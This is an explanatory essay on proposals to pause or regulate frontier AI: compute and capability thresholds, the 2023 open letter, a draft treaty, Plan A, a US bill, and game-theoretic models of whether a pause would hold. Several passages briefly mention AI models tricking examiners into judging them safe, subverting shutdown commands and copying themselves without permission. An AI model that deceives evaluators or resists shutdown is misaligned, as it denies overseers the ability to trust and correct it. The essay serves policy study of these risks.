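# Pausing AI Development or Regulating It Worldwide: What Rules Should Target and Whether They Can Be Enforced

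## A temporary halt, lasting rules, and what a rule can apply to

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Many of their developers fear that later generations could help users make weapons or attack computer networks, or could act against the wishes of their operators. Since 2023, people have debated two competing responses. A *pause* halts the development of more capable frontier models until a set date or until stated conditions are met. *Standing rules* let development continue under lasting legal duties, such as testing or licensing.

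The case for a pause is that companies are learning to make models more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them. Halting work on capabilities would give researchers time to improve control, and governments time to prepare, before somebody makes an irreversible mistake. The case for lasting rules rests on the technology's benefits and on doubt that a halt would hold. Governments already let companies develop drugs, aircraft and cars while holding them to safety duties. Those duties don't expire after six months, and a developer who keeps working also keeps learning how to make the product safer.

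*Pacing* lies between the two. It deliberately limits the speed of frontier development without stopping it. Its supporters, including 1,386 employees of frontier companies in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argue that society may need to gain time at short notice and should build the means to do so beforehand. Pacing can still require a pause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits that no lab would cross until it can understand and monitor its models well enough (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A lab that reached such a limit unprepared would have to pause.

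### One model from data to download

A temporary halt or a lasting rule has to name a quantity, an event or an act that an inspector can recognise, rather than simply forbid dangerous AI. It could apply to the data a model learns from, the computing power that goes into it, what the model can do, or what people do with it.

A company building a model first collects data: web pages, books, program code and scientific papers, much of it copied in bulk and then filtered. A data rule applies at this stage. It might forbid some material, such as detailed work on dangerous viruses, or require the company to tell a regulator what it used. In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) wanted developers of anything larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to register details of their training data and state in advance what they expected the model to be able to do. A data rule can shape what the model learns,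 but it has little effect once training ends. By then, what the model has learned is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and deleting the original files does not remove it. A gap in the data also does not stop a finished model from looking up the missing facts online.

The next stage is training. Thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict text, and then reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The total number of arithmetic operations is the *training compute*, counted in FLOP. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a duty or a ban applies. The company can calculate its training compute in advance from the number of chips and how long it plans to run them, so a regulator can step in before the model exists. But compute is only a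 proxy for danger. As methods improve, a run below the threshold can produce a model that would have required a run above it a year earlier. A compute rule also has nothing left to stop once the run is over, and the finished model is a file that thieves can copy.

Next, testers find out what the model can do. A *capability threshold* is a measured ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, that triggers a duty or ban. Regulators might ask a model to break into computers or spread copies of itself, two examples from *Pause For Thought*, an October 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Such tests measure danger more directly than counting operations does, but they require a model that already exists. Testers can examine partly trained versions and halt training early, but a dangerous version may already be on the company's servers by the time a result crosses the threshold. The essay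 also raises two worse possibilities, that a model could trick its examiners into thinking it safe or be so capable that it endangers people from inside the test environment.

Companies do not always release a model as soon as they have trained it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company had held GPT-4 for more than six months after training to study its safety, Business Insider reported. *Deployment* means putting a model to use, and a company can deploy a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI increasingly helps to build its own next version, and that the world cannot see what goes on inside the labs. Taken far enough, this practice becomes *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and train their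 own more capable successors. A rule that covers only release to customers would not apply to such internal use.

A regulator has the widest choice of tools at release (external deployment). It can demand a licence, require labels on synthetic images, or order a product off the market. It can also act on harm that has already happened, whereas rules that apply earlier must rely on prediction. China already requires approval for products such as chatbots. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, took this as proof that governments can slow releases if they want to, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). But a release rule comes too late to prevent an earlier theft, an accident in testing, or anything the company has already done with the model in-house.

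Finally, other people build on the model. While the company keeps the parameters on its own servers, it can cut off a customer who misuses them. If it publishes them, the model becomes *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and alter it and the developer can no longer withdraw it. In The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, likened sharing such models to handing out blueprints for biological weapons. Once a model is published, only laws aimed at conduct remain. Manheim suggested making developers, application builders and users jointly liable for misuse, which would at least give each of them a reason to watch the others.

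Where people want a rule to apply depends largely on what they fear. Release is the obvious point to regulate for people worried about fraud or biased decisions, but it is far too late for those who think the model itself is the hazard. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing, cites limiting the deployment of language models but not their training as an example of "totally mis-aimed regulation".

### Why one country's rules may not be enough

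A national law reaches only the companies within that nation's power, but much of frontier AI crosses borders. Customers abroad use models over the internet, open weights can be downloaded across borders, chips can be shipped, and developers can rent foreign data centres. Nora Belrose, a critic of pausing whose predictions *Pause For Thought* quotes at length, expected illegal labs in the pausing countries to train on hardware elsewhere. She also expected the least safety-minded researchers to join employers abroad, possibly working remotely, and governments outside the agreement to spend heavily to get ahead.

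A country that restrains itself may therefore lose its lead. Supporters and opponents of a moratorium both accept this. Manheim, who wants one, writes that a halt by a single company or country would favour the least responsible actors. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by industry employees, describes the same pressure, with no company or country wanting to slow down alone. The Future of Life Institute answered this concern in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) by arguing that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That holds only while the lead is longer than six months, and it does not support the case for a longer pause.

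A government can still negotiate by offering to stop if others do, and signing only when enough of them have agreed. The parties would then need a way to check that the others are keeping their word (*verification*) and a way to deal with countries that stay out. The usual proposal is to deny those countries advanced chips. How far the United States and China are willing to cooperate matters more here than any domestic law.

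### The open letter of March 2023

The dispute took its present form just after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and made public about a week later, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that the halt should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The institute saw lasting rules as compatible with a halt, and the letter, which has 31,810 signatures, also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, certification, and liability for harm.

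The letter's target was vague. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, objected that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Altman complained that the letter "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause". The Future of Life Institute answered that training compute is a good proxy for power, so a pause could cover training runs above some compute threshold and leave existing products and most research alone. But OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could only have guessed where to set the threshold.

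Mitchell was also one of four researchers who replied formally, because the letter cited their work. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that companies deploying systems now cause the harm, through worker exploitation, data theft and a flood of synthetic media. They wanted the law to make developers disclose training data and model designs, and to hold them responsible for their products' output. These rules would apply near the beginning and near the end of the life cycle above, with no cap on training in between.

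Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, defended the research itself. In the transcript *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun accepted regulation of products that reach the public but saw no purpose in regulating research and development, because he expected that work to make the technology safer. Ng thought competing labs and countries would never slow down voluntarily, and that a law forcing them to would be worse. Both men also relied on the belief that human-level AI was decades away, and LeCun compared safety work on it to designing seat belts before anyone has built a car. That belief has become harder to defend, since the employees' statement of July 2026 reports that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Ng's point about enforcement still needs an answer because it does not depend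 on the forecast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter asked for far too little. *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted a limit on training compute that would fall as algorithms became more efficient. He also wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

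The companies kept developing AI. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit to a pause. That May, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping its creation would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. All three have since changed their positions. Sutskever signed the 2026 statement on pacing, and Altman and Brockman now want labs to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

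Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute conceded that no pause had happened and that the race had, if anything, intensified. By then, its requests had changed to standing rules. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists registration of large computing resources, audits, and licences for deployment. Axios credited the letter with making deep fears about AI respectable. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that its authors had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

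### Three kinds of pause

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a written debate on pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was. *Pause For Thought* sorts their positions into categories, three of which are useful here because they differ in when the halt starts and what ends it.

A *simple pause* starts now and runs for a fixed period. This was the letter's request, and nobody in West's debate defended it. Companies probably needed more than six months to prepare for their next large run, so the pause might not have stopped anything. It could also do harm through what the debaters called compute overhang. Chips keep improving while training is paused, so when the pause ends, developers can jump straight to much larger models and skip the gradual steps in which they would have found faults. The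 pause would, however, allow some extra time for safety research.

A *surgical pause* starts just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study, and ends before rivals catch up. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the leader can stop for almost two years and still stay ahead. A leading lab could do this without anyone else's agreement, but it would need to know when AI is about to become dangerous and how large its lead is, and it might know neither. Pachocki's limits are one attempt to define in advance when to pause.

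A *regulatory pause* lasts until a competent regulator exists. In Manheim's version, every country would at once pass a law banning, from 2025, the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 without review by an international body with power to refuse. The pause would then be the first stage of lasting rules, so governments mostly wouldn't have to choose between the two. One worry is that the regulator would approve almost nothing, making the pause permanent by default. People who expect models to deceive their examiners worry instead that it would approve too much. They would accept only a total stop, which isn't a pause unless it has an end date or a condition for ending it.

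Belrose rejected all of these. In *AI pause will likely backfire* she argued, among other things, that a halt would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on outdated models. *Pause For Thought* offered thin evidence in reply, based on asking a handful of such researchers, who said that GPT-4 was still keeping them busy. After the debate, Manheim thought that the two sides differed far more in their predictions than in their values. Those who expected safety research to succeed opposed a pause, while he thought most of the pessimists would change their minds about a particular system if shown that it was safe.

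## What the pause agreements and the lasting rules on offer would require

The 2023 open letter left most terms of a halt for later. Researchers and legislators have since written fuller proposals, three of which would stop frontier development for at least some time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to wipe out humanity. The second proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in *AI 2040* in July 2026. It describes year by year what the American and Chinese governments ought to do, and is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario,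 an agreement in 2029 delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The third proposal is a bill for the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarised its terms in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026. Congress has not passed it.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Large training runs, and research that makes AI more capable | Progress above a shared, rising ceiling; from 2035, all progress beyond the best human experts | Superintelligence permanently; advanced AI development for a time |
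| Who must obey | Member states, with action against outsiders too | The United States and China, then other countries | People and companies under US law |
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | The two governments, by bargaining | A new federal agency |
| Penalty | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or military strikes | Each side can disable the other's chips | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison |
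| What ends the halt | Agreement between the two countries; no date | Confidence that AI is safe, around 2040 | Working rules and a model review process |

### What the texts forbid

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but their draft limits the number of operations used in training because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities beforehand. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to disclose all code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and obtain written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, but nobody could give them more than 10²³ FLOP of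 further training.

To back up the limit on training, anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The threshold is based on how long cheating would take. At a realistic rate, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore train a small model but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

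Better algorithms would weaken these compute limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began would need less than 10²² after a little over four years, and its developer would not have to report it. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on spreading a training run across scattered computers. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work, which is conceivable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a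 new approach to AI, and such a group would be much harder to find than a data centre.

Under Plan A, the two countries first declare their computing facilities and stop all new training while they negotiate, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. When training resumes, frontier companies must publish their research and disclose their algorithms, so that people anywhere can spot a dangerous advance. From the early 2030s, both governments raise their ceilings on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount, stopping at roughly the level of the best human minds. The pause is meant to let millions or billions of models at that level work, inside heavily guarded data centres, on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan.

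One drawback of disclosure is that it gives the newest methods to any secret project. One reader wanted criminal penalties for spreading research instead. In a reply beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors thought such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to harsher measures if there was political will and the harms could be reduced.

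The US bill's main difficulty is its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar include any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This sets the bar at human level, far below the word's usual meaning, and an opponent could argue that models already on sale meet it. The sponsors are also inconsistent about some lesser dangers. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* places systems that can subvert shutdown commands under the permanent ban, but in the summary, the new agency only supervises the removal of that ability. A developer could therefore have to destroy a model under the first version but only repair it under the second.

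Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let existing models keep running because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That assumption has become harder to defend. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. In one experiment, Claude agents made about four times as much progress on an open problem in safety research as two people had made in a week, although humans chose the problem and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A halt signed now would have to prevent models like these from doing the forbidden research. Inspectors would then need to know what the chips are being used for, which is more intrusive than checking that nobody is training models.

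### Who decides, and what happens to a cheat

Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries backed it. If they disagreed, the existing ban would stay in force. Inspectors would need the Council's consent to enter a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom other members would offer asylum.

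Penalties rise in steps. A country under suspicion has five days to explain itself, after which the Council can demand extra monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. If that fails, or if time is too short, any member with credible evidence may sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, attack a data centre. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. Countries that never signed face the same threat and cannot buy AI chips from members. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. It might deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China, the two countries most able to cheat, accepting an airstrike on its own soil as a treaty procedure.

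Plan A relies on a different threat, in which either government can disable the other's AI chips but would lose its own as well. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute before it reaches that point. Such a dispute arises in the scenario when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem and American ones want a ban, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic asks why any government would give a rival that much power over its economy on those terms. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the warning of dangerous AI might be a disagreement among experts. A country less dependent on AI chips might also disable both countries' chips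 simply to gain an advantage.

One of the plan's authors replied that they would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that open research combined with mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present race. That may be true once the agreement exists, but it does not give a cautious government a reason to sign. In the scenario, China wants a deal because it has fallen behind and fears being overtaken for good. The critic doubts that a confident, rising power would see itself that way. The author answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, though by the same reasoning the country that is ahead has the least reason to want one.

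The critic also objects on privacy grounds that Plan A would give governments physical access to the data passing through nearly all AI chips. The plan would reserve at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that keep no record of what people ask, and allow up to 100 billion H100-equivalents without that protection. The critic thinks the plan would still work if it allowed much more private use and dropped its ban on advanced open-weight models.

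The US bill avoids these diplomatic problems by requiring American developers to stop whether or not anyone else does, while the government pursues agreements and export controls abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Setting up a cabinet-level agency, hiring its experts and writing its rules could easily take longer than that.

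### A brake to build now and use later

Some people in the industry want to be able to stop without deciding to stop today. Anthropic argued in the same June 2026 essay that the world should have the option of a slowdown or a temporary pause. Under its conditions, several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same circumstances, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which the essay doesn't settle. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

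This is a weaker commitment than Anthropic's in 2023. According to Sanders's office, the company said then that it would pause the scaling of its models or delay their deployment if they outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic could keep that promise alone, but the new condition depends on its competitors and on a verification system that does not exist. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, concluded that the company wanted people to talk about an option it did not plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. Anthropic says that pausing alone would change who leads and achieve little else. Both could be right, since a company can sincerely want an agreement and still profit from not having one.

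The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for less. They want Washington to back joint work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Willison 2026). The core request contains no threshold, date or penalty. That probably helped it win endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), because a company can support developing ways to slow AI without agreeing when to use them. OpenAI's later proposal of common capability limits would at least provide a trigger for slowing down. The main weakness of the approach is that it may take too long. Anthropic points out that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build, and does not think AI will allow that much time.

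### Lasting rules without a halt

Supporters of standing rules would forbid particular abilities or uses and let other AI development continue. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. The organisers gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself without permission, but left the final list to governments.

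Somebody would then have to enforce these limits. In a 2023 essay on governing superintelligence, OpenAI's leaders suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect and audit the largest projects and restrict what they deploy. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, instead proposes an agency that would set standards and certify whole countries. Each government would license and inspect its own companies, and members would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries. Exporting countries would then have a reason to join even if their governments cared little about the danger.

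Much of the case for this approach rests on how much a halt would sacrifice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Astral Codex Ten supports Plan A but describes holding back technology as historically one of the worst bets available, because even a little of it leads to avoidable poverty and death. A rule against AI that copies itself would deprive society of very little by comparison, and governments would not have to search for every cluster of 17 chips. Plan A tries to meet the objection by putting each new generation of models to work as the ceiling rises. It forecasts yearly economic growth in double or even triple digits, far above what any economy has yet achieved.

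Advocates of a halt answer that such rules take effect too late, after somebody has trained a model with the forbidden ability. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, because once such a model exists, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. They also doubt that a licensing agency would know what to approve, since neither regulators nor any standards body knows how to align advanced AI. And rules that need every government's consent will tend to forbid only what the least worried government is willing to give up. In Plan A, for example, the disputed technique would have stayed legal if Xi had not yielded.

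A halt also needs consent, so the least worried government can weaken it or refuse to sign. But once an agreement is signed, if governments disagree about what to allow, a list of red lines lets developers continue with anything not yet banned, while the draft treaty keeps large training runs illegal until both powers agree to allow them.

### How a halt would end

Deadlock prolongs such a ban, so its signatories need to know in advance what would lift it. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions: a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, settled agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They think this could take decades and that five years might not be enough.

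Plan A argues that a halt that long would probably collapse first. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons: arms-control agreements tend to break down within a few decades; inspectors would find perhaps 98.5% of existing chips, and a government that hid the other 1.5% could use them to build a decisive military AI in somewhat more than ten years; and as training got cheaper, a university's computers would eventually be able to produce dangerous models. The world would also remain exposed to wars and engineered pandemics that safe AI might have prevented. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with harsh compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one Plan A author's personal estimates, and the 50% case doesn't quite match the draft treaty, which allows exceptions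 for safety evaluations. The disagreement over timing is about whether the agreement or a hurried attempt at alignment is more likely to fail first.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the conditions for raising a hypothetical compute cap signed by China and the NATO countries. A good condition should accurately track whether the danger has fallen, be easy to verify, leave governments some control over their own affairs, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy highest and finds that it usually conflicts with verifiability.

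A fixed term shows the conflict most plainly, because the end date is easy to verify but has no connection with safety. Developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend its last year preparing an enormous training run, and lobbyists know exactly when to apply pressure. A period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to check, but it provides little evidence about the stronger models that the cap has prevented, and a group that wanted the cap to stay could cause accidents on purpose.

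A council of scientists could address the real question more directly by estimating, for example, the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the cap. A government might still reject the estimate because it worries more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI, or because it will accept more risk than the council would. Governments could instead ask the experts a narrower question, such as whether a model resists attempts to make it produce harmful material. Finke describes one such trial, in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none defeated it in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government relying on the first result would have lifted the cap for a system that was not secure. Companies would also stand to gain or lose billions of dollars on the verdict, which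 would give them a strong incentive to build models that pass the test whether or not they are safe.

Signatories may also want to leave early, for instance because a country outside the agreement is catching up. Finke would let them leave on four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The draft treaty requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. That country can still face attack after it leaves. These terms would discourage countries from leaving, but they might also discourage governments from joining, particularly those unsure how they will judge the risk in a few years.

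Finke recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A government eager to resume would then only have to withhold its agreement and wait, whereas under the draft treaty it would remain bound. Finke also thinks governments could avoid the exit problem by banning dangerous abilities directly, as the red lines campaign proposes. Such a ban could be permanent because it would never block a safe model. But nobody has yet defined a dangerous ability in terms that a determined developer could not get around.

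## Models of risk and rivalry: when delay makes the world safer

How long a pause should last depends on how quickly the danger falls during it and how long rivals would keep to the agreement. Nobody can observe either in advance, so researchers use mathematical models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks when two rival countries would both gain from pausing AI, and for how long each would still have time to react if the other cheated.

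The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that better AI systems speed up research on their successors, so the second half of the gain in capability takes only about three months. A pause in the model therefore starts from AI far more capable than GPT-4, the level at which the 2023 open letter proposed stopping.

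### Two kinds of danger

Gan expresses danger as a hazard, the chance in a given month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, provided they have not already lost it:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, speed is how fast F is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h(F), is the ongoing danger of having a model of that capability in use. The speed term is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes the danger from training while it lasts, but the danger from models already in use remains.

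Going slowly does not help by itself. If a developer takes twice as long over the same advance, the monthly danger from training is half as large but lasts twice as long, so the total stays the same, while each dangerous model is in use for longer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, finds that if safety research achieved nothing, holding capability research to a small fixed share of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making companies do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

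Delay helps mostly by raising S. A year of safety research at the usual effort, 5% of a company's computing power, adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. A model that would have had a hazard of 10% a month has a hazard of 3.6% after a year of such research and 1.3% after two.

Gan derived the figure of 0.36 from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, not from any measurement of safety research. In the example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and good regulation cuts this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause produced the 40% and calculated how productive safety research must be to achieve it. Total hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.51, or 0.37 of the original, and the small difference between 0.37 and 0.36 is the danger of waiting. Because the model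 assumes that a year of safety research would help this much, it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that.

### If only one country pauses

Gan adds a second country that starts six months behind and races at full speed throughout. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it relies increasingly on its own slower research and needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. Gan chose the rates to produce the 12-month figure, which is another AI Futures Project estimate.

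In the model, a leader that spends those 12 months on safety research greatly reduces the danger, but some other ways of slowing down increase it.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when one country finishes | Chance if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
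| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Gives 5% of computing power to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Caps its own monthly hazard | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The middle column rests on the large assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, for example by some defensive intervention. If it can't, the follower continues with its weaker safety practices, and the leader's pause achieves little. Sharing safety knowledge would then matter a great deal. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would still be 94% if nobody paused, but 47% if the leader did.

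The result for the hazard cap counts against the AI Futures Project's view that such a cap is the ideal form of regulation if governments can carry it out well. The cap lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But it slows the leader mainly in the late stages, and the follower catches up just when its AI is most dangerous. The AI Futures Project wants the delay to come late because smarter AI would make each month of safety research more valuable. Gan holds that value constant, so late delay has no such advantage. In some versions of the companion paper, where safety research does become more productive as AI improves, late delay is beneficial. Whether a hazard cap is wise for one country may therefore depend on how much advanced AI would help to make its successors safe.

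Gan also fixes the follower's behaviour in advance, whereas the AI Futures Project hopes that China might slow down if the United States did. It points out that slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to copy or steal. If China were about to overtake, the United States could speed up again. But a rival may not hold back throughout a long pause. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader, which it can do if the leader stops for long enough.

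### How long both countries could keep to a pause

If both countries pause AI development but continue safety research, neither gains on the other, so the pause can last longer than a year. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 27% with a 12-month pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36, provided that both comply and that the first to finish ends the danger. Each country would still gain by cheating if the other failed to react in time.

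The *response window* is the time available to react, which equals the time a secret program would need to catch up with the halted leader. It is 12 months at the start of the pause, but it shrinks because both countries keep installing chips, which gives a secret program that starts later more computing power. Such a program would need only 8.6 months if it started after one year of pause, and 5.7 months after two. The gap between the two countries' best models looks the same throughout.

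To find when this makes an agreement unworkable, Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that secretly advances undetected gets 3.2, while the one still pausing gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. The average payoff from cheating is therefore 1.0 plus 2.2 times the chance of escaping detection. This is less than the 2.5 from mutual pausing if that chance is below 68%, so inspectors need to catch only about one cheat in three.

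As the window shrinks, inspectors have less time to catch the same share of cheats, so monitoring has to become more intensive. At the start, monitoring costs each country 0.86, less than the 1.5 that each gains from pausing instead of racing. After 24 months it would cost 1.80, so both governments would rather race. Cost and gain are equal at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
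|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do as much safety research as the leader, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

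Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous. Gan lowers the risk when both countries comply from 10% to 6.8%, which gives each country more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring. When monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement needs a window of almost 14 months but starts with only 12. With cheaper monitoring, only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause remain at month 31.8, too few for a secret program to catch up before everyone restarts, so that date does not mark a breakdown. Plan A's five-year pause would run past every date in the table.

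A government that thinks its rival's success could be fatal would want cheating to succeed less often than two times in three, even if an agreement with those odds may look stable on paper. Under Gan's formula, keeping the chance of undetected cheating down to 10% takes six times as much monitoring at the start, at a cost of 5.2, which is more than three times what either country gains from the pause.

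The shrinking window is the most robust of these results because it requires only that computing power keep growing during the pause. A treaty that also froze the stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking. The dates are much less reliable because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration.

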